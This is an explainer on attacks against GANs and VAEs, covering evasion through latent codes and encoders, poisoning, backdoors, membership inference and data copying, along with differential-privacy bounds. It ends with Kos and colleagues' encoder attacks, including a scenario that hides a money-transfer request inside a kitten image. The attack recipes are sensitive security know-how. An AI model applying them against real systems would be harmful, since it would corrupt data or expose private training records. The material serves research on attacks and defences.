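# Adversarial attacks on GANs and VAEs, and why generators fail differently from discriminators

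## How GANs and VAEs work, and the ways a model can be attacked

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new samples, such as images, sounds or rows of a table, which follow the distribution of its training data. A model trained on photographs of faces, for example, produces faces of people who don't exist. A classifier instead takes an existing sample and returns a label, usually with a confidence score, such as "panda, 90 per cent". People attack both kinds of model, either to spoil the output or to extract information that the owner meant to keep private.

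Research on attacking classifiers came first and is much larger. Work on attacking generative models began around 2016, mostly with two designs, the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the variational autoencoder (VAE). The "adversarial" in GAN refers to a contest between two networks during training, whereas an "adversarial attack" involves a real opponent.

### The GAN: a generator and a discriminator

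In the design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) set out in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a short vector of random numbers, into a sample $G(z)$. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns the probability that it is real. Training pits the two against each other over a single expression:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \Big( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]}_{\text{real samples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{generated samples}} \Big)$$

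The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over real samples $x$ on the left and over random latent codes $z$ on the right. The average of $\log D(x)$ is high when the discriminator scores real samples near 1, and the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is high when it scores generated samples near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the whole expression and the generator to lower it. The generator can lower it only by producing samples that the discriminator scores as it would real ones.

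In each training step, the training program draws a small batch of latent codes, runs them through the generator, and runs the outputs and an equal number of real samples through the discriminator. It computes the gradient of the expression (how the value would change if each discriminator parameter changed slightly) and adjusts those parameters to increase the value, leaving the generator unchanged. Then it draws new latent codes and adjusts the generator's parameters to decrease the value, leaving the discriminator unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one update of each. They noted that fully optimising the discriminator every time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would make it overfit to the particular training samples instead of learning the distribution behind them.

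Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is then almost flat, which leaves the generator with little gradient to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. This has the same end point, but its gradient is about a hundred times as strong when $D(G(z)) = 0.01$.

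In theory, the contest between a GAN's generator and discriminator has one solution, in which the generator matches the data distribution exactly. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real data and $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. When the two distributions match, that fraction is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than chance. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which don't exist. A real GAN can also collapse, so that many different latent codes give nearly the same sample.

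### The VAE: an encoder and a decoder

A VAE also has two networks, but they work in sequence. In Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the encoder takes a sample $x$ and returns a distribution $q(z|x)$ over latent codes, normally a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each dimension $j$ of the code. The decoder, which is the VAE's generator, takes a code drawn from that distribution and rebuilds the sample. Training minimises this loss:

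$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + D_{\text{KL}}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The part with $\log p(x|z)$ is the reconstruction error: it is small when the decoder, given the code, assigns high probability to the original sample. The other part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It compares the encoder's output with a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, and in that case works out to

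$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

The KL term is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which means the code carries no information about the input. Good reconstruction needs codes that differ from image to image, but the KL term penalizes those differences. Without that penalty, the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere, and a code drawn at random from the prior might land in a gap where the decoder was never trained.

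Kingma and Welling also showed that the negative of the loss is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the sample. Lowering the loss therefore raises the guaranteed minimum probability of each training record.

In each training step, the program draws a batch of samples (Kingma and Welling used 100), and the encoder returns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each. The program then draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and forms the code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. Gradients cannot pass through a random draw, so this "reparameterisation trick" supplies the randomness as a separate input, $\epsilon$, and lets gradients reach the encoder through the addition and multiplication. The decoder rebuilds the samples from $z$, the program computes both terms of the loss, and one gradient update changes the encoder and decoder together. After training, the program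 generates new samples by drawing $z$ from the prior and decoding it, without the encoder.

The VAE-GAN is one hybrid of the two designs. It keeps the VAE's encoder and decoder and adds a discriminator during training, which replaces pixel-by-pixel error as the measure of reconstruction quality. Kos, Fischer and Song's *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (2017) attacks the VAE-GAN along with other models.

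### Five places to attack

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) divide GANs and VAEs into the same five parts, which differ in what they reveal: the training data, the latent code, the generator or decoder, the discriminator or encoder, and the generated data.

Sun and colleagues class the discriminator and the encoder as auxiliary networks, which help the other network learn and which the developer can discard after training. That is usually true of the discriminator, but whether the encoder is still needed depends on the application. Kos and colleagues describe a scenario in which two people share a VAE to save bandwidth, with one encoding pictures and the other decoding them, so the encoder stays in use. A text-to-image system starts from noise and a prompt, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) leaves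 the encoder out of its generation pipeline. Editing an existing picture does require the encoder.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that its output is wrong. The input may be the image given to a VAE's encoder or, for any generator, the latent code. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so the model can pass every ordinary test.

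Other attacks aim to obtain information. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. If the training set consists of a clinic's patients with one particular disease, membership reveals a person's diagnosis. In extraction, the attacker tries to recover the training records themselves or copy the model. Records can be recovered if the model has memorised them, meaning it has stored them closely enough to reproduce them. To copy the model, the attacker builds a working duplicate from its answers to queries.

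Which attacks are feasible depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs, as a customer of a web service does. Mixed cases are common with generative models, since an owner may publish the generator and keep the discriminator private.

### Measuring a leak, and limiting it

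A membership attack normally gives each record a score, and the attacker labels every record above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members correctly labeled, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members. Lowering the threshold can catch more members but also flag more non-members, and the ROC curve plots the two rates against each other as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

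The AUC can hide a serious leak. If an attack recognises 5 per cent of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, its AUC is only 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, even though those members are fully exposed. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, say 0.1 per cent, makes the leak obvious.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what the owner releases. A randomised training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $T$ and $T'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

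$$\Pr[A(T) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(T') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the trained model would have come out much the same with or without you in the data. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. $\delta$ is a small extra allowance and should be well below one divided by the number of records.

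If $S$ is the set of outcomes on which the attacker answers "member", the inequality in the definition becomes true-positive rate ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$ × false-positive rate + $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack can identify more than about 0.27 per cent of members, plus $\delta$. The guarantee also covers anything computed from the model alone, including its generated samples.

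### Diffusion models, and the VAE inside them

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a real sample and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise, minimising $\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, where $x_t$ is the noisy sample and $t$ is its noise level. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced latent diffusion, which first trains an autoencoder to compress images, then runs the diffusion on the compressed latent codes and decodes the result in a single pass. They trained two variants of the autoencoder, both with a discriminator that scores patches of the reconstructed image, and one variant is a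 VAE with a slight KL penalty. A system that uses this variant therefore contains a VAE that gets some of its sharpness from GAN training. Rombach and colleagues released their autoencoders and noted that the same one can be used for many diffusion models, so an attacker may have white-box access to this part even when the rest of a system is closed.

### Where GANs and VAEs are still in use

The founding attack papers mostly targeted stand-alone GANs and VAEs. Since then, according to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, diffusion has replaced GANs as the dominant approach to high-fidelity generation because it trains more steadily and covers the data better. GANs are still faster, since they need only one pass through the network, while the original diffusion method took 1,000 and later samplers take tens.

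That advantage has brought discriminators back in distillation, where a slow "teacher" model is used to train a fast "student". GAN objectives are now widespread there, as *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) notes. In *HiDream-O1-Image*, HiDream.ai (2026) used a discriminator alongside other objectives to cut its image model from around 50 steps to 28. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained one-step text-to-image students with an adversarial loss as the only objective, plus a penalty to keep the discriminator stable, and used the teacher only for the starting weights. Their students beat the multi-step teachers on FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), and the student built from Stable Diffusion XL scored 11.03. Such a student takes noise and a prompt and returns an image in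 one pass, so it functions as a GAN generator, whatever model it started from.

Synthetic records raise the most obvious privacy concerns of any use of generators. A hospital that cannot share its patient tables may train a generator on them and share the generated rows instead. CTGAN and TVAE, a GAN and a VAE for tables, both date from 2019. Medical imaging now uses latent diffusion too. *MedIL* (2025) builds on it to generate medical images at arbitrary resolutions.

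VAEs are now mainly used for compression inside larger generators. In November 2026 Ning, Zhang and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion*, still called latent diffusion with a VAE the dominant approach to high-resolution images, and *DiffusionBench* (2026) lists the VAEs of Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image among the widely used ones. Their training objectives vary. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) describes the standard objective as a combination of reconstruction, perceptual, KL-type and adversarial losses. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, dropped both the KL and the adversarial loss and found that, with billions of training images, the results improved. By Kingma and Welling's definition, a model trained this way is hardly a VAE, and findings about attacks that depend on the KL term may not apply to it.

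In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the VAE's encoder with a frozen, pretrained vision network such as DINOv2 and trained only a new decoder, again with an adversarial loss. The Stable Diffusion VAE compresses a 256 × 256 colour image into 4,096 numbers. Their default encoder keeps 196,608, as many as the image itself has, and its reconstructions scored better (an FID of 0.49 against 0.62). *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that diffusion models of 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters learn faster and generate better images with such an encoder than with the FLUX VAE. In fine-tuning, the VAE-based models overfitted badly after 64 passes through the data, while the others stayed stable through 256. If that result holds up, it also matters for privacy, because overfitting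 and memorisation tend to go together.

A more radical option is to drop the encoder and run diffusion directly on pixels, as HiDream.ai does in a model with more than 200 billion parameters. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that models trained on pixels from scratch learn more slowly. A model that started with a VAE and switched to pixels late in training matched the latent model's quality and ran 3.18 to 4.75 times as fast. Jiang and colleagues put pixel methods level with latent ones or ahead on ImageNet, a standard image collection, but Ning and colleagues still place them behind the best latent models. The VAE remains the default at the end of 2026, though its lead is smaller than it was a year earlier.

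## Why producing data exposes different weaknesses from judging it

Sun and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit different weaknesses in GANs and VAEs than in classifiers, because GANs and VAEs produce data instead of labels. They base this argument on the models' inputs, their outputs, and the lack of any label or score.

A generative model has more kinds of input to attack than a classifier. Besides altering the sample the model receives, which is the only option against a classifier, an attacker can search among latent codes for one that produces something bad.

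A generator's outputs also reveal more about its training data than a classifier's do, because the generator is trained to produce outputs that resemble that data. An outsider can learn a good deal about the faces in a training set from ten thousand generated faces, but almost nothing about the pandas a classifier learned from when its output is "panda, 90 per cent". Sun and colleagues conclude that generative models are especially vulnerable to membership inference and other attacks on the training data.

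The usual membership attacks on classifiers rely on confidence scores. A classifier tends to be more confident about records it trained on, so a very high score suggests that a record was in the training data. Apart from the discriminator, no part of a GAN or VAE returns such a score. Sun and colleagues list this as a weakness of generative models, which is odd because it makes the attacker's job harder. Two parts of their argument therefore conflict, since the outputs reveal a lot about the training data as a whole, but the attacker gets no direct measure of whether any single record was in it.

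Generators and discriminators are both deep neural networks that can overfit, and both learn from data that an attacker may have tampered with.

### Which attacks apply to which part

The table shows how Sun and colleagues matched attacks to parts in 2021. A dash means they believed the attack does not apply, and "untested" means they knew of no attempt. Attribute inference is guessing a hidden fact about a person, such as a diagnosis, from facts the attacker already has.

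| Part | Evasion | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Model extraction | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Yes, through the latent code | Yes, from generated samples | Yes | Yes | – |
| Discriminator | – | Yes, from its scores | Untested | Untested | – |
| Encoder | Yes, through the input sample | Untested | Untested | Untested | – |
| Decoder | Yes, through the latent code | Yes, from generated samples | Yes | Yes | – |
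| Training data | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Poisoning appears only in the last row because the table sorts attacks by where the attacker intervenes, even though the damage shows up in the generator.

The table's row for the encoder is the least settled. Sun and colleagues mark privacy attacks on the encoder as untested there, but in the text they call them almost impossible because the latent code is random. That reasoning looks weak against an attacker with white-box access, who can read the encoder's mean and standard deviation, which are not random.

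### When a discriminator is worth fooling

After training, nobody normally acts on the discriminator's score, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it. The table therefore has a dash for evasion of the discriminator, but the dash is wrong if someone keeps using the discriminator after training.

Anomaly detection shows most clearly why someone would attack a discriminator. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes training a GAN only on normal data, then flagging any sample the discriminator scores low. If the system screens network traffic or payments, an attacker would want to raise a malicious sample's score so that it isn't flagged.

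Developers have also kept discriminators to improve a generator's output. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) uses the discriminator's score to decide which samples to discard, and *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses the discriminator's gradients to refine generated samples. In both methods, the discriminator affects what users receive, though an attacker would need some control over the latent codes to exploit it.

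A discriminator can also guard a separate classifier. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) tested common evasion attacks on images and found that the discriminator gave the altered images low scores. But *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) found that ordinary discriminators often missed the alterations, and proposed a GAN that also takes into account which class the classifier chose.

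The theory gives some reason to favor the later result. In deriving the best discriminator, Goodfellow and colleagues fix its score only where real or generated samples can occur. A perfectly trained discriminator could give any score elsewhere, which is where one would expect to find anomalies and adversarial images. Low scores there are useful, but training doesn't guarantee them. An attacker who knows the discriminator is being used as a defense can also search for an image that fools both it and the classifier.

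### What counts as failure when no output is correct

If a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon, anyone can see the mistake. The face a generator produces from a random latent code can't be checked this way, because no particular face is the right answer.

Sun and colleagues count a generative model as broken if it produces the intended sample at low quality, a sample the attacker chose in advance, or a sample unlike its original output. The attacker's chosen sample may lie inside or outside the model's normal range. A portrait generator that returns a shoe has clearly failed, but one that returns a different plausible face has failed only if somebody needed the original face, as when a VAE is supposed to rebuild a particular photograph.

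Every claim that an evasion attack on a generative model succeeded needs a reference point, such as the original input or the attacker's target, and a measure of distance from it. This makes results harder to compare than classifiers' error rates. Two images can be close in pixel distance but look clearly different to a person, or be far apart and look alike.

A generator can also fail badly at privacy while every output looks excellent. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) points out that a generator that produces only near-copies of its training data can still do well on common quality measures, even against held-out data. This is because these measures compare whole collections of images, and the training set is itself a good collection of realistic images.

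The standard check for overfitting in a classifier is to compare its performance on training and test data. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) describes the usual substitute for GANs, comparing the discriminator's average output on the two sets. But this measures only the discriminator, and the owner may be releasing only the generator. Testing the generator for memorisation requires a different check, typically whether generated samples lie closer to the training records than real test samples do.

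### Whether generators are harder to attack

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of membership inference against generative models, argues that membership is harder to infer from these models than from classifiers because, without a confidence score, an attacker will find overfitting harder to detect. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) agrees that generative models give attackers few clues.

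This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who call generative models particularly vulnerable to the same attack. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker can access. Hayes and colleagues got around the missing score by using a discriminator, either the target's own or one they trained on generated samples. With the target's own, they identified every training record of some models. But a discriminator is a classifier, so their most successful attack on a GAN is little evidence that the generator is an easy target.

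It is better to test with an attacker who has only generated samples. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023) point out in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* that this is also more realistic, because an owner has little reason to release the discriminator. They attacked GANs trained on genetic data and on small photographs. On one of the genetic datasets, the best attack on a standard GAN reached an AUC of 0.66, and on the photographs the AUCs were barely above 0.5. At low false-positive rates, their attacks still found up to ten times as many members as guessing would on the genetic data, and two to six times as many on the photographs.

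Olagoke and colleagues judged that GANs leak less than earlier work had reported for classifiers and other generative models. They left open whether GANs are more private or whether nobody has found the right attack yet. I think this modestly supports Hayes and colleagues on GANs, but offers little support on generative models in general, because VAEs and diffusion models leak more in the same comparison.

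### The generator's indirect view of the data

GANs may differ from the others because their generator never sees a training record. The discriminator sees the records, and the generator learns only from the discriminator's gradients. In the version of training where the generator tries to raise $\log D(G(z))$, the gradient for its parameters $\theta_g$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_g} \log D(G(z)) = \left(\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta_g}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \log D(x)\Big|_{x = G(z)}$$

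The right-hand factor describes how each pixel of the generated image should change to make the discriminator more likely to classify the image as real. The left-hand factor converts those pixel changes into parameter changes. The formula contains no real images. A VAE's loss, by contrast, compares the decoder's output directly with a training record, and a diffusion model trains on noisy versions of real records.

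Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that GANs might have a statistical advantage because the generator learns only through the discriminator's gradients, so parts of the input are not copied directly into the generator's parameters. But those gradients can still carry a lot of information about the training data. If the discriminator overfits until its score peaks sharply at each training record, its gradients will push the generator towards those records.

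The optimality proof for GANs shows that the generator's best strategy is to match the data distribution. In practice, that distribution is a finite training set, so a generator with unlimited capacity and perfect training would output only the training records, each equally often. Real GANs avoid this to the extent that their networks are limited and their training stops before reaching the optimum.

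Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, tried to prove the intuition for models trained with differential privacy. They start from stability, which is how much the model's loss can change when one record leaves the training set, and show that stability limits the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate). This limit is much looser for diffusion models than for GANs. One reason is that the diffusion loss they study weights each noise level $\sigma$ by $1/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so when the noise is low, cutting $\sigma$ to a tenth multiplies a record's weight in the loss by about a hundred.

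However, a looser upper limit doesn't prove a bigger leak, and the experiments showed a smaller difference than the theory suggests. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, attacks on models trained without privacy protection reached an AUC of 0.74 for the GAN and 0.75 for the diffusion model. With weak protection ($\varepsilon = 10$), the gap widened to 0.53 for the GAN and 0.60 for the diffusion model. The two attacks also differed, and the one on the GAN used the discriminator's scores, so these figures don't show how much the generator alone leaks.

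### Matching a distribution and copying records

A generator that matches the data distribution and one that copies its training records can both produce realistic samples. A model small enough to work out by hand shows the difference. Suppose the training set is five people's ages: 21, 34, 35, 58 and 90. Place a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on each age and average them:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x - x_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

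Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate. Generating a new age means picking one of the five at random and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who wants to know whether 90 or 80 was in the training set can compare the density at each.

| Bump width | Density at 90 (member) | Density at 80 (non-member) | Density at 90 after removing 90 from the training set |
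|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 15 | 0.0059 | 0.0062 | 0.0007 |

At width 0.5, the model nearly copies its training data, producing values like 89.7 and 34.2, and the density makes it easy to tell that the 90-year-old was in the training set. At width 15, the bumps merge and the non-member 80 gets a slightly higher density than the member 90, so comparing densities no longer shows who was in the training set.

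The last column shows that the 90-year-old's membership is still visible to an attacker who knows the other four ages and the width. This attacker could work out what the model would look like without the 90-year-old, and the density at 90 would be about an eighth as high. Removing the 35-year-old lowers the density at 35 only from 0.0157 to 0.0130, because someone else in the data is nearly the same age. Differential privacy has to protect people against this attacker, and the wide bumps do not.

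Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, also argue that estimates in sparse regions depend on only a few records, and that deep generative models can have this problem. In their experiments, which focused on VAEs, the most heavily memorised records were not necessarily outliers, so an owner can't find the people at risk just by looking for unusual records.

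Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, give a formal definition of copying. Let $p$ be the real distribution and $q$ the model's. A generated sample is a copy of the training record $x$ if it falls in some ball $B$ centred on $x$ for which

$$q(B) \ge \lambda\, p(B) \quad \text{and} \quad p(B) \le \gamma$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets how far the model must over-represent the neighbourhood to count as copying, and $\gamma$, which limits the neighbourhood's size. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that 2 per cent of people are within a year of 90. The width-0.5 model puts about 19 per cent of its output in that range, more than nine times the real share, while the width-15 model puts about 1.2 per cent there. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, only the width-0.5 model counts as copying.

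Under this definition, a perfect model, with $q = p$, has a copy rate of zero, and one that returns random training records has a rate of 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show why it helps to check each record separately, using the example of a generator that returns a training record 40 per cent of the time and poorly fitted points otherwise. An earlier test based on average distances misses the copying because the poorly fitted points offset the copies in the average.

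The definition misses some kinds of copying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it would not catch a generator that put a colour filter over its training images, because the results are far from the originals in pixel values. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) adds a case in which the real distribution is concentrated around a training record. An accurate model is then likely to reproduce the record without over-representing it, so the definition does not count this as copying.

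An absence of copies does not establish privacy either. In *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) argue that owners of synthetic data too often treat it as private because no real record visibly reappears. They cite attacks that succeed on data that has passed checks for copies, and warn that rare records are especially exposed. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes one such attack, which collects many generated samples, finds dense clusters and treats the area around each cluster's centre as a stand-in for training records.

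### What Lin, Sekar and Fanti proved

If matching the distribution hides individuals better than copying does, a GAN that has learned its distribution well should offer some privacy without special training. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) prove two versions of this claim in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*. In both, the owner trains a GAN on $m$ records and releases only generated samples.

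The first theorem concerns differential privacy when the owner releases $n$ samples. It makes three assumptions:

- The discriminator's score stays between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and reversing the sign of any allowed discriminator gives another allowed one.
- The discriminator's parameters stay within a fixed range, and a small change in them changes the scores only slightly.
- For any two generators the GAN could learn, a weighted sum of discriminators can express the logarithm of the ratio between their densities.

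The last of these is the hardest to satisfy. It holds if the generators are invertible networks and the discriminators have two more layers. But an ordinary GAN generator turns a short code into a much larger image and is not invertible in that sense.

Under these assumptions, the samples are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and

$$\delta > \frac{n\,\Gamma}{\varepsilon\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})} \left( \frac{2\Delta}{m} + \tau \right) + 2\xi$$

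Here $\Gamma$ measures how complicated the weighted sums of discriminators have to be, $\tau$ accounts for the errors from imperfect training, and $\xi$ is the small probability that the argument fails.

The proof compares generators trained on two datasets that differ in one of $m$ records. Swapping that record changes the average score that any discriminator gives the training set by at most $2\Delta/m$. Each generator is close to its own training set, as measured by the discriminators, so the two generators are also close to each other. Under the assumption about density ratios, this closeness limits the KL divergence between them. Releasing $n$ independent samples multiplies the divergence by $n$, and the last step converts the result into a value of $\delta$.

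If $\tau$ and $\xi$ are negligible, $\delta$ grows in proportion to $n/m$. This guarantee is very weak. An owner who published $n$ randomly chosen real records would satisfy differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = n/m$, because each person's record would appear with probability $n/m$.

With 10,000 training records, 1,000 released samples, and $\varepsilon$, $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ all equal to 1, the theorem gives a $\delta$ of about 0.32, while publishing 1,000 real records gives 0.1. A useful $\delta$ would be well below 0.0001. The theorem only sets an upper limit, so this doesn't show that generated samples leak as much as real ones. But the limit is too high to reassure a hospital, and Lin and colleagues recommend adding private training. If the error $\tau$ isn't negligible, it raises the limit further, because the formula multiplies $\tau$ by $n$ and more training data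 doesn't necessarily remove the error.

The second theorem, on membership inference, is more encouraging. The attacker has one record and can draw unlimited samples from the generator, but cannot see its parameters. Lin and colleagues assume that training in effect picks a generator at random, using a specific formula that favours generators that give the training records high probability. Given the finished generator, a training record then has the same distribution as a generated sample, so the attacker only has to decide whether the record came from the generator's distribution or the real one.

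How well anyone can do that depends on the total variation distance $r$ between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. No attack can have a true-positive rate that exceeds its false-positive rate by more than $r$, and so

$$\text{AUC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + r - \tfrac{1}{2} r^2$$

For a GAN, results on how well such models generalise give an upper limit on $r$ that shrinks as $m^{-1/4}$, again if the other training errors are negligible. Lin and colleagues' derivation shows that the AUC's excess over ½ shrinks this way. In their abstract, they describe the AUC itself as doing so, which can't be literally right, because an AUC near zero would make no sense as a limit on the best attack.

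Because the limit on $r$ shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, halving it takes 16 times as much data. If the limit were 0.2 with 10,000 records, the AUC could be at most 0.68. Lowering the limit to 0.1, and the maximum AUC to 0.595, would take 160,000 records.

Experimental results agree with the direction of the theorem. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which GANs resisted membership inference better as the training set grew, and *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) reports that such models preserve privacy. However, Lin and colleagues concede that the theorem's assumption about how training picks a generator is unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

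Even if it did hold, it would protect members only on average. With $r = 0.1$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent could still identify up to 10.1 per cent of the people in the training set. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$ would limit this to 0.27 per cent.

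## Evasion through the encoder: small input changes that alter the reconstruction

Kos and colleagues describe a scenario in which a sender encodes pictures to save bandwidth and a receiver decodes them. The attacker can't alter the transmission but has a copy of the VAE that the sender and receiver share. The attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, with small pixel changes that move its latent code close to that of a picture containing a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The sender sees a kitten and passes it on, but the receiver's decoder produces the request. The sender and receiver can also be one system that encodes data and decodes it later. If a surveillance system stores its video as latent codes, whoever analyses the footage later may see scenes that never happened.

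### Three ways to mislead an encoder

Kos and colleagues built three attacks and tested them mostly on a VAE-GAN. In each one, the attacker starts from a source image $x$, leaves the model's parameters alone, and uses gradients to search for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda \,\|x^* - x\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the changes fainter. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the attacker still is from the goal, and each attack defines it differently:

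- The classifier attack first trains a small classifier $f$ on the encoder's latent codes. Its loss is $-\log f_t(\text{enc}(x^*))$, which is small when the classifier gives the altered image the attacker's chosen label $t$.
- The VAE-loss attack reuses the VAE's training loss, but compares the output with $\hat{x}_t$, the reconstruction of a target image, instead of with the input: $-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x^*)}[\log p(\hat{x}_t|z)] + D_{\text{KL}}(q(z|x^*)\,\|\,p(z))$.
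- The latent attack ignores the decoder and minimises the distance between the altered image's code and the target's, $\|\text{enc}(x^*) - \text{enc}(x_t)\|_2$.

The table shows the average distortion and running time on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of street-number photographs. Distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Attack | Distortion, MNIST | Distortion, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 examples, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 examples, SVHN |
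|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 |

On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, a distortion of 2.96 is about 0.105 per pixel, or a tenth of the range from black to white. Random noise of similar size barely affected the reconstructions, so the attacks depend on the direction of the changes as well as their size. The VAE-loss attack is slow because it must run the decoder at every step.

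The latent attack and the VAE-loss attack worked about equally well on MNIST, but the latent attack worked far better on SVHN. When the target was a zero, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, against about 5 of 100 from the VAE-loss attack. The latent attack also distorted the SVHN images 19 per cent more on average, but that hardly explains a seventeenfold difference. The classifier attack had the lowest distortion on SVHN only because Kos and colleagues never found a setting at which it worked.

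They call the latent attack the best of the three overall, but on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the VAE-loss attack gave better reconstructions with less distortion (8.98 against 9.78). The target also matters. On MNIST, the latent attack never produced a recognisable 8 when they aimed it at the code of one randomly chosen 8, but it succeeded 12 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the source digit, when they aimed it at the average code of all the training 8s.

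### Why the attached classifier was easier to fool

The classifier attack looks almost perfect when judged only by the classifier's predictions. The classifier was 98 per cent accurate on ordinary MNIST digits. On the altered images, its accuracy fell to zero for nine of the ten target digits and to 2 per cent for the other, and nearly all its wrong answers were the label the attacker wanted.

The reconstructions were much less impressive. To judge them automatically, Kos and colleagues decoded each altered image, encoded the result again and classified the new code:

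$$\hat{y} = f\big(\text{enc}(\text{dec}(\text{enc}(x^*)))\big)$$

By this measure, the classifier attack never succeeded when the target was 4. Most of those reconstructions looked like 5s. When the target was 0, the classifier attack succeeded 29 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the source digit, while the latent attack succeeded every time.

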